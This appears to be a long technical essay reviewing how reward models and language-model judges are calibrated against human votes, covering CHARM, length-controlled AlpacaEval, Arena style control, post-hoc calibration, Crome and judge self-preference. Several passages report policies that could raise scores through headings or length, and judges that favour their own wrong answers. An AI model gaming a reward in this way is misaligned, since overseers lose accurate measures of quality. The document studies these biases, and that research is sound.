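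The formula doesn't show the direction of the error. In another experiment, language model judges compared the SimPO model's answers with those of DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a low Mismatch Degree of 0.104. It chose the SimPO model 213 times, fewer than the roughly 290 implied by the ratings, so it slightly underrated the model that other judges overrated.

### Results after retraining

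Zhu and colleagues tested the reward models on RM-Bench, which measures whether a model's scores respond to small differences in content but not to differences in style. As a control, they retrained each reward model on the same pairs, labeled according to its original scores. The table gives average scores.

| Reward model | Mismatch Degree | Original | Retrained, original labels | Retrained, CHARM labels |
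|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Skywork gained the most, 1.6 points on average and 5.2 on the chat portion. BTRM, which had the lowest mismatch, got slightly worse. Mistral's average rose just as much in the control with the original labels, so its gain may not come from changing the labels.

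Zhu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.747 between Mismatch Degree and the gain from calibration, and recommend using Mismatch Degree to tell which reward models need correcting. When they kept Skywork and changed the over-valued model, the average gain was 1.6 points with the SimPO model and 0.6 with Gemma-2-27b-it, whose Mismatch Degree was 0.225. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose Mismatch Degree was 0.032, calibration lowered the average by 0.1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fits the pattern less well. Its Mismatch Degree was 0.088, but calibrating on it still added 1.8 points on chat, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training pairs rather than from removing an excess.

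The correction carried over to models that had no part in the calibration. The retrained Skywork model's win rates for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and mistral-large-2402 moved closer to those implied by their ratings. This is good evidence that the reward model learned something more general than the SimPO model's signature. It also means the correction affects responses from sources that nobody checked for an excess.

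Training directly on human votes didn't have the same effect. After Skywork was trained on 55,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, its RM-Bench average fell to 60.4 and its Mismatch Degree was still 0.459. Zhu and colleagues explain that such datasets include few comparisons with the over-valued model, whereas a rating combines evidence from all of a model's opponents. When they fitted offsets for four models at once, so that every pair matched its Elo-derived win rate, the RM-Bench average was 71.6, almost the same as with an offset for one model.

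### When one offset corrects too much

A single offset lowers the score of every response from the over-valued model, including those that the reward model scored correctly. Suppose half the prompts are casual chat and half are mathematics, and human voters would prefer the over-valued model in 42% of comparisons on both. The reward model prefers it in 95% of chat comparisons, because the model's tone raises its scores, and in the correct 42% of mathematics comparisons. An offset of −1.9 brings the overall average down to the correct 42%, but the model still wins far too many chat comparisons (74%) and now wins far too few mathematics comparisons (10%).

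The obvious fix is to fit a separate offset for each category. In the example, this would subtract 3.3 on chat and nothing on mathematics. Ratings from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) could supply the targets. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added leaderboards for eight occupational fields and one for expert-level prompts in November 2025. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model to predict a separate set of ratings for each prompt. But finer categories have fewer votes behind each rating, which makes the targets less certain.

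Even an offset for each prompt would shift a model's good and bad answers to that prompt by the same amount. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports, from more than 100,000 Arena comparisons, that more capable models are more accurate on average, but most of the variation in accuracy lies within a model. An offset based on source cannot correct a reward model's errors in ranking answers from the same model. Retraining on the new labels may change those rankings, but the calibration target does not ensure that they improve.

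An offset is also the wrong correction if the reward model exaggerates every difference. The engineer could turn 88% into 76% by subtracting 0.84 from the strong model's scores, or by multiplying all score differences by 0.58. Subtraction would reverse the ranking wherever the strong model's response led by less than 0.84, while rescaling would change no rankings. *WildReward* (2026) allows for both kinds of error by fitting a slope as well as an offset when converting score differences into probabilities. Exaggeration can't explain the SimPO case, because shrinking the differences would only move 79% towards 50%, and the ratings imply 42%.

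The clearest sign of a possible overcorrection in CHARM is the shift in emoji use in its training pairs. Calibration reduced the ratio of emoji in chosen responses to emoji in rejected ones from 2.38 to 0.61, so the labels went from favouring emoji to disfavouring them.

Removing the original preference for emoji looks justified. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that GPT-4 favours emoji and human voters don't. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a regression of Arena votes on several style features, which suggests that voters were close to indifferent to emoji. The emoji coefficient was −0.0039, compared with +0.2381 for length.

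Even if emoji had no effect on which answer wins, the ratio could be below 1, because the over-valued model should lose more often than it wins. If that model wins 42% of pairs and is the only one of the two that uses emoji, the ratio should be 0.42/0.58, or 0.72. If the reference model uses some emoji too, the ratio should be closer to 1. The observed 0.61 is therefore lower than the Elo target would explain. Either the all-or-nothing labels gave the over-valued model fewer than 42% of the wins, or its responses with emoji lost more often than its other responses.

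This probably means that CHARM replaced a bias towards emoji with a weaker bias against them, at least in the labels. Reward models can learn such biases from very little data. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favoured lists to a training set, at a rate of 0.7%, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Those pairs differed only in formatting, which made the pattern unusually clear. CHARM's pairs differ in many ways, so the effect on the reward model may be smaller.

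Emoji don't explain the original excess in every reward model either. Zhang and colleagues gave FsfairX 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for emoji, and it scored the version with emoji higher in only 15% of them. Yet FsfairX had the second-highest Mismatch Degree in CHARM's tests. Labels that disfavour emoji would strengthen its existing bias against them without correcting the real reason it overrates the SimPO model.

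### Human votes as a yardstick

CHARM can only be as good as the ratings it matches, and style affects those too. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) found that raters sometimes prefer an answer with factual errors to one that is too short or has grammatical mistakes. When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the ratings for length and formatting in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models. CHARM uses GPT-4o-mini as its reference model, so part of the standard for the SimPO model comes from GPT-4o-mini's style.

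The RM-Bench results fit this concern. On the benchmark's hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, CHARM raised the scores of Skywork and FsfairX but lowered those of the other three reward models. Mistral fell from 37.5 to 36.3 and BTRM from 37.1 to 34.8. If the excess had mainly reflected a preference for elaborate style, removing it should have raised scores on these pairs. The new labels may instead have replaced a preference for one model's style with a preference for another's.

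Defenders can reply that CHARM works with any set of ratings, including style-adjusted ones, which *RSI Arena* (2026) says have been Arena's default view since May 2025. If adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini's rating by 30 points and left the SimPO model's unchanged, the SimPO model's target win rate would rise from 42% to 46%. But adjusted ratings may also leave out real quality, such as the step-by-step reasoning that Li and colleagues give as an example. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government-backed arena, notes that their analysis couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a signal of quality.

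Ratings also depend on who votes. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's magistral-medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. An engineer calibrating to the younger group would keep a gap that the older group doesn't endorse. Weighting votes to match the intended users, as Petrova and colleagues do with census data, reduces this problem if the engineer knows who those users are.

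The mix of prompts also matters, and it changes. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into comparisons. Arena says these sessions have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. The new votes also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term to its rating formula to account for that advantage. This correction for source within the human ratings themselves is defensible, because who wrote the earlier turns doesn't indicate how good the new answer is.

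CHARM seems fairly robust to ordinary changes in the ratings. Zhu and colleagues repeated the calibration with later ratings of 1316 for GPT-4o-mini and 1278 for the SimPO model. These narrowed the gap from 57 points to 38 and raised the target win rate to about 45%. Skywork's RM-Bench average fell only from 71.5 to 71.4, although its chat score fell from 73.9 to 72.5. A small change in the target matters little when the reward model starts 37 percentage points away from it, but it would matter more for the engineer, whose reward model is only 12 percentage points off.

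The Elo formula can also predict the wrong win rate for a particular pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that the Bradley-Terry odds fail for similar models in Chatbot Arena, and that the deviations remain after accounting for the prompt's topic. Using direct votes between the two models would avoid the problem, if there are enough of them. The SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini come from different developers, so the problem may be smaller in CHARM's main experiment than for an engineer comparing two versions of one model.

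The most serious fault is that Elo ranks models, not responses. A reward model that detected only the source of a response, and gave the engineer's strong model a lead of 1.15, would have a Mismatch Degree of zero. It would match the raters' 76% exactly without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in its own experiments, where equal Elo ratings under two evaluators do not mean that the evaluators agree on individual responses. A low Mismatch Degree is therefore weak evidence that a reward model scores responses well, while a high one is much stronger evidence that something is wrong.

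Maia Polo and colleagues avoid this fault by fitting their correction to individual votes. Their method, Bridge, models a judge's score as

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the response

where β allows for a difference in scale and γ measures what the judge adds or takes away for each feature, relative to people. They estimate these numbers from human votes on the same responses, then remove the γ term. An engineer could include source among the features, and its coefficient would be the excess that CHARM tries to remove, estimated with other features held fixed. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features at all, Bridge already matched human judgments better than the raw scores did. Finding out which features cause the excess takes more data, and Maia Polo and colleagues caution that their estimates describe associations rather than causal effects.

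### What the remaining gap contains

In causal terms, CHARM makes the total effect of source on the reward equal to the total effect of source on human votes. Arena measures the effect on votes well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the platform chooses the two models a visitor compares. Visitors therefore can't send their hard questions to a favourite model, and blind voting keeps them from rewarding a familiar brand. The engineer still has to assume that the effect would be the same for the prompts and people the reward model will serve.

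The method also assumes that all of this effect belongs in the reward. In the worked example with models A and B, the gap in raters' utility was 1.6, of which 0.8 came from quality, 0.6 from length and 0.2 from a bonus for A's brand. If a reward model trained on those ratings had a gap of 2.2, matching it to the raters would remove 0.6 and leave 1.6. Half of the remaining gap would still come from length and brand, because the raters share those biases.

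A reward model can also match the total gap without matching its parts. It could reach the same gap of 1.6 with 0.3 from quality and 1.3 from headings. Its Mismatch Degree would be zero, but a policy trained on it would learn to write headings.

Finally, CHARM assumes that the excess contains no information about quality. This is true by definition if the goal is to predict how people will vote, since anything that doesn't affect votes is then an error, but it can be false if the goal is correct answers. Where the engineer's raters overlooked the weak model's mistakes, calibrating to their votes would train the reward model not to penalize those mistakes.

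## The case for correcting length and style instead of source

The engineer could also correct the reward for particular features, such as length, headings and bold text, instead of source. Source covers every difference between one model's answers and another's, including accuracy, while length is only one measurable part of that difference. If the strong model scores higher partly because it writes longer answers, the engineer can subtract the effect of length and keep the rest of the model's lead. Unlike subtracting a constant for each source, this also changes comparisons among one model's own responses, so it can stop a policy from raising its score just by writing more.

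To correct for a feature, the engineer has to know how much it raises the reward and whether it should raise it at all. The earlier regression without source estimated the value of 100 words at 0.55 instead of 0.3, so the size of the correction depends on how the regression handles source.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has a GPT-4 judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Its developers at first left length uncorrected because human raters had a similar preference for longer answers. But a public leaderboard gives model developers a reason to exploit the judge, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that changing the prompt was enough to do so. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when they told it to answer with as much detail as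 possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their remedy was to fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices. For an evaluated model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, it has three terms:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(ΔL/sd) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The logistic function comes from the Bradley-Terry model. The θ term is the model's overall strength. ΔL is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, sd is the standard deviation of that difference, and the tanh function reduces the effect of each further increase in length. In the last term, γ_x is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ describes how strongly a model's results depend on that difficulty.

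After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

Suppose a model's strength term is 0.4, its longer answers typically add 0.6, and the instruction term is zero. Its uncorrected win rate is about 73%, and its length-controlled rate is 60%.

The length coefficient φ is fit separately for each evaluated model, so its estimate comes from comparing a model's relatively long answers with its own relatively short ones. Comparing answers within a single model is a form of source adjustment.

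The correction made the benchmark much harder to exploit. The baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. An older version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, while a Mistral model tuned on preference data dropped eight. The Mistral model's answers were more than twice as long. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

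These results date from early 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo was the leading model, and they are limited evidence on whether length deserves credit. The Arena ratings came from uncorrected votes, which include the voters' own preference for length. Closer agreement with those ratings after the length correction suggests that the GPT-4 judge favored length more than the voters did, not that length is worthless. With judges that undervalue length, like the six that Maia Polo and colleagues tested, setting the length term to zero could move the scores further from human votes.

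### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In 2024 Li and colleagues applied the same idea to human votes. Their regression for a comparison between two anonymous models is

P(left model wins) = logistic[β_left − β_right + γ · Z]

Each model has its own β, which determines its rank. Z lists the differences between the two answers in four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The regression learns one value of γ for each feature and applies it to every model, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval gives each model its own length coefficient. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

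Adding these features noticeably changed the rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose, while Grok-2-mini and GPT-4o-mini fell. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT model. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. LMArena later extended the method to emoji and sentiment, and acknowledged that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

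Arena appears to still use style control for text. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena has logged every change to its ranking methods since July 2025, and by 26 October 2026 the log contained no entry withdrawing style control. On the search leaderboard, however, Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings the default in August 2025 after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently. How style in votes is treated now matters for reward models too. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that since July 2026 the site has also ranked models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences.

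### When length is a bad control

Both regressions keep a separate term for each model, so neither removes source. They estimate how far one model would lead another if their answers had the same length and, in Arena's case, the same formatting. In causal terms, this is a controlled direct effect of source. Dubois and colleagues use that term and call length an "undesirable mediator".

Whether this is the right effect depends on why longer answers win. In the worked example without the brand bonus, model A's answers are 200 words longer than B's, and raters value each extra 100 words at 0.3. The table shows three possible explanations.

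| Why longer answers win | Real quality gap | Gap left after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Raters simply like length | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two thirds of length's effect comes from useful facts | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Raters like length, and deeper answers are also longer | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the second case, A's extra 200 words contain facts worth 0.4 to the reader. Length is then a mediator of real quality, so setting its term to zero removes a third of A's true advantage. The regression estimates the effect of length correctly, but the engineer should have kept most of that effect.

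In the third case, the regression overestimates how much raters favor length. Suppose deeper reasoning makes some answers both longer and better, but nobody has measured depth. Among answers from one model, each extra 100 words then goes with 0.2 more quality, on top of the 0.3 that raters add for length alone. The regression attributes the full 0.5 to length and subtracts 1.0 from A's lead of 1.4.

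Comparing answers of equal length understates A's lead. At the length midway between the two models' averages, B's answer is 100 words longer than usual for B and A's is 100 words shorter than usual for A, so B's answer is deeper than its average and A's is shallower. Length is a collider here, because source and depth both affect it. The error favours whichever model usually writes less, so the same regression would exaggerate A's lead if B were the longer-winded model. Collecting more votes would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

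Dubois and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version of this problem. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Short answers then always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at full length. The correction raised GPT-4's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. No ordinary developer would submit such answers, but a model that gives short answers when it has little relevant information would produce a milder form of the same pattern.

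Li and colleagues proposed avoiding such errors with randomised trials that would measure the effect of style directly. An easier experiment with the same aim is to rewrite an answer so that only its length changes.

### Calibrating rewards without knowing the source

Both regressions need to know which model wrote each answer, which a developer scoring arbitrary text may not know. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, therefore left source out. They assume that a reward model's score r(x) is the sum of a true reward r*(x) and a bias b that depends only on a measurable feature c, such as length:

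r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x))

To estimate the bias at a given length, they average the scores of all responses of about that length. With r̂(c) as this local average, the corrected difference between two responses is

r(x₁) − r(x₂) − [r̂(c₁) − r̂(c₂)]

If responses of around 2,000 characters score 1.2 on average and those of around 1,000 characters score 0.5, the longer response must outscore the shorter one by more than 0.7 to win. A refined version replaces the simple average with locally weighted regression, which fits a line through nearby points and gives the closest ones the most weight. The method needs no human labels or retraining, and it processed 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor.

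Huang and colleagues tested it on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The best version, which subtracts 0.001 for every character and then applies the local regression, raised average accuracy by 3.11 points. The average strength of the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Correcting for the number of lists instead of length raised accuracy by about 1.9 points.

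The method assumes that longer responses are, on average, neither better nor worse than shorter ones. This is false when the better model also writes more. If lengths in the worked example are normally distributed within each model, then in a pair with one response of A's typical length and one of B's, the longer response has an 88% chance of being A's, and its quality is on average 0.61 higher.

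The calibration treats that 0.61 as bias. Over all responses, it cuts A's lead from 1.6 to about 0.45, less than half of the 1.0 quality gap that would remain if it removed only the true effect of length. The straight line with a slope of 0.55 left 0.5. The flexible curve does slightly worse because it follows the jump from B's typical length to A's more closely. An engineer who knows the sources can avoid this error by adjusting for source.

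The method also did well in a test that pooled responses from 184 models. After calibration, eight reward models ranked the models about as consistently with Chatbot Arena as they did when corrected with length-controlled AlpacaEval's regression. But the correction can remove much of the quality gap without changing the ranking. In the worked example, A still comes first, with a lead of 0.45.

Calibration is safer when one model writes all the responses, because source then can't confound length. Huang and colleagues also sampled five responses per prompt from a single model, picked the best and worst by calibrated reward, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. Compared with the original rewards, calibration raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model. The prompt can still confound length, however. If prompts that need long answers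 also tend to receive high scores, the local average will count some of that difference as length bias.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the method can overcorrect. They applied it to two reward models and measured accuracy on RM-Bench separately for pairs where the better answer is more elaborate in style and pairs where it is plainer.

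| Reward model | Better answer is elaborate | Better answer is plain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, original | 86.68 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| GRM, calibrated | 69.52 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| FsfairX, original | 88.43 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| FsfairX, calibrated | 59.64 | 80.07 | 71.28 |

A reward model indifferent to style should be about equally accurate on both kinds of pair. Calibration brought GRM close to that, but it turned FsfairX's 39-point advantage for elaborate answers into a 20-point advantage for plain ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the reversal.

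### Whether longer answers are better answers

All of these corrections treat length as separate from quality. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide a response's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass usually grows with length, and they measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the response is given the prompt.

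Some of the paper's experiments separate length from information. A GPT-4 judge preferred a GPT-4 answer to the same answer pasted three times in a row, which was longer but contained nothing new. The judge also marked down answers filled with broad, unrelated details, so it doesn't always reward length. However, entropy measures unpredictability rather than usefulness, so it doesn't distinguish a needed fact from an irrelevant one.

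They then asked human raters to compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with its answers under three instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the instructed answers won. For the last column, raters instead compared each instructed answer with one from the same 200-word length band.

| Instruction | Human raters | GPT-4 judge | Judge, length-controlled | Human raters, similar length |
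|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 | 29.56 |
| Be detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 | 56.02 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 | 58.88 |

GPT-4 wrote every answer, so source can't explain the differences. With the last instruction, people preferred the new answers two-thirds of the time, but the new answers' length-controlled score was no better than that of the ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable.

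Dubois and colleagues would count the same result as a success. They want a benchmark to measure the model and not the wording of its instructions, so the score should stay near 50% when only the instructions change. That aim is reasonable for a leaderboard but poor for training a policy, because the policy has to learn whether to write the fuller answer.

In the last column, people still preferred the improved answers to answers of similar length 58.88% of the time, so length control seems to have removed an advantage that didn't come from length alone. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4 wrote the length-matched answers to a word limit, which may have made them worse.

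Comparing answers of similar length can also show how much of a model's improvement isn't due to longer answers. After DPO, three Tülu 2 models wrote longer answers and won more often. Against baseline answers of similar length, they kept between 68% and 84% of their gain in win rate.

### What readers want and what sways a vote

The evidence on formatting gives less support for treating style as quality. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, it chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with an affirmative opening 88.75% of the time. Bold text may help a reader find the main point, but an opening such as "Sure!" adds no information.

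People share many of these tastes, but less strongly. In a set of Arena votes, the preferred answers were 20% longer on average than the rejected ones. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged, they were 36% longer. In UltraFeedback, another dataset with GPT-4 labels, the difference was only 13%, and the preferences for formatting were weaker too. There, GPT-4 scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average score determined the label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging these qualities one by one reduces the influence of format. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

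In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people with reward models on pairs that a language model had rewritten to change mainly one feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the preference of a strong reward model. Neither correlation is strong, but they have opposite signs, so the reward model was rewarding features that people slightly disliked.

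This is consistent with the finding that people like detailed answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers with redundant phrases, while Hu and colleagues asked for more content. People can want more content without padding, and word count doesn't distinguish between the two.

The average of −0.12 also hides a difference between features. Reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, and models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. A correction that treats all five features alike would therefore remove a preference for structure that readers share.

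Bharadwaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to fix the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. After retraining, disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, which they attribute to overcorrection. The added pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they trained the reward models to favour it less even when, as with structure, the models had already favoured it about as often as people did.

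Even human preferences don't settle what counts as quality, because a reader can like an answer at a glance and not want it on reflection. Wu and Aji observed votes that favoured a fluent answer with factual errors over a short correct one. Those votes are probably of this kind, since a reader who later acted on the wrong answer would regret choosing it.

The raters in the study of rewritten pairs had to read closely and justify most of their choices in writing. They favoured structure more, and jargon less, than the labels in the reward models' training data did. One would expect this difference if lists help readers and jargon mainly impresses them. But the rewriting also isolated each feature and made it easier to notice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, so closer reading may not explain the difference.

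Users' behavior after reading an answer may be a better guide to its usefulness than their first reaction. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, includes signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces and whether they have to try again. For language model judges, the gap between what they prefer and what is useful may be wide. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that the judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

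### Methods that aim to spare quality

The simplest remedy is to delete every training pair that contains a suspect format. When Zhang and colleagues removed pairs with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data, and accuracy on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They did better by training a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalising any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and accuracy on the difficult questions was 72.8%.

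The test left out benchmark pairs in which only one answer used the format, so it couldn't show whether the correction hurt judgments where formatting was useful. The penalty also doesn't account for source. If stronger models use more lists, a score that measured quality perfectly would still correlate somewhat with lists, and training would push against that correlation.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from quality instead of style. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the causal attributes of a good answer, such as factuality and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, which gives the reward model pairs that differ mainly in an attribute that should affect its score. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels them as ties. Since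 neither answer is relevant to the question, the reward model learns not to reward length and polish by themselves.

This design partly protects useful length. If completeness is on the list, the improved answer may be longer and still win. The rewriting model's style also appears in both winning and losing answers, since its improved answers win and its worsened ones lose. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points, with larger gains in safety (13.2) and reasoning (7.2). Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the causal attributes, and they class length and formatting as spurious from the start. The method's weakness is that if the language model's list omits a quality, such as tact, no pairs are made for it.

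Shinoda and colleagues change the reward model's internal activity instead of its training data. They looked for neurons whose activity tracks one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a response, they set those neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median activity. They do this to estimate what the reward would be if the responses matched on all five features.

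The intervention avoided the large reversal that calibration caused, but it also removed little of the bias. On RM-Bench, FsfairX's accuracy went from 88.43% to 88.95% when the better answer was elaborate and from 49.82% to 49.04% when it was plain. Policies trained on the altered rewards still improved. With GRM's rewards, a Llama model's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.53% to 41.89% and its uncorrected win rate from 47.47% to 50.13%, while its answers stayed about the same length. However, a neuron that tracks length across many models' responses may also track depth or accuracy, and choosing neurons by correlation doesn't separate length from those qualities.

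Information-theoretic debiasing, which Shinoda and colleagues trace to Miao and colleagues (2024), acts during training and uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A developer can penalise the mutual information between the reward and a named feature, or limit the reward model to the information it needs to predict preferences. The penalty has the same problem as calibration. In the worked example, if quality has a variance of 1 within each model, its correlation with length is 0.26, so the penalty would count a perfect reward as biased. Limiting the information has the opposite problem, because it can preserve any style feature that helps predict votes.

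The methods therefore need different things to be true.

| Method | Features it treats as spurious | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Length | Length adds nothing readers should want, and nothing unmeasured affects both length and preference |
| Arena style control | Length, headings, bold text and lists | The same holds for all four features, and each has the same effect for every model |
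| Post-hoc calibration | Any feature the developer measures | Responses with more of the feature are no better on average |
| Separate quality and format scores | Bold text and lists | Better answers don't use more of either |
| Crome | Everything outside the list of causal attributes | The list is complete, and the rewrites change only what they should |
| Neuron intervention | Five style features | The selected neurons carry no information about quality |
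| Mutual-information penalty | Any feature the developer names | True quality is independent of the feature |

These conditions can hold for one kind of prompt and fail for another. Numbered steps help someone install software but add little to a letter of condolence. If the strong model uses lists mainly where they help, the engineer should estimate the effect of lists separately for each kind of prompt, or the correction will penalise the model for choosing the right format.

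## How much of a judge's preference for a source is earned

Every correction described so far requires the engineer to know how much of the source gap would remain between responses of equal quality. The best evidence on this comes from language models used as judges, because researchers can have a model judge its own responses alongside others'. They call a model's tendency to favour its own responses self-preference.

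A judge's win rate for its own responses mixes favouritism with merit. Let δ be how much better the judge's response is than a rival's, on the Bradley-Terry scale, and let b be the extra credit the judge gives its own. The judge then chooses its own response with probability

P(judge chooses its own response) = σ(δ + b)

σ again converts a score difference into a probability, so only the sum of δ and b affects the result. A judge that chooses its own responses 88% of the time could have written better responses (δ = 1.99) and have no bias, or it could have a smaller lead in quality (δ = 1.15) and some bias (b = 0.84). The engineer can't tell these cases apart without other evidence about quality.

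### Judges that mark their own wrong answers

One solution is to use questions whose answers a program can check. Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 2025) had 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and a set of programming tasks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

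The researchers then looked only at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They call a vote for the judge's own answer legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong. The table shows the results for the largest Qwen judge, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over the seven rivals.

| Measure | Mathematics | Facts | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for its own answer, all pairs | 55.2% | 52.5% | 30.7% |
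| Share of its votes for itself that were legitimate, when one answer was right | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Votes for its own answer when only the rival was right | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. A high share of these models' votes for themselves are legitimate, meaning that the model's own answer was right. This is weak evidence for the conclusion, because the share depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 95% of the pairs in which only one answer is right. If it voted for itself every time without reading either answer, 95% of those votes would still be legitimate.

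The last row is more informative, but some of its figures are probably based on few cases. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 100% of the time against five of the rivals, most of them small models that would rarely solve a problem it had failed. It did so 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small.

The harmful rate is only one of the two rates needed to calculate a controlled direct effect. It holds quality fixed by counting only cases where the judge's answer is wrong and the rival's is right. The researchers would also need to know how often the judge chooses a wrong answer over a right one when another model wrote the wrong answer.

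### Subtracting a gold judgment

Most preference data contain no answers that a program can check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore estimated quality with a gold judgment, the majority verdict of three other language models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own responses minus the win rate that the gold judges give the same responses:

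DBG = average of σ(δ + b) − average of σ(δ)

They used 500 prompts from each of three datasets, which cover general instructions, translation and truthfulness.

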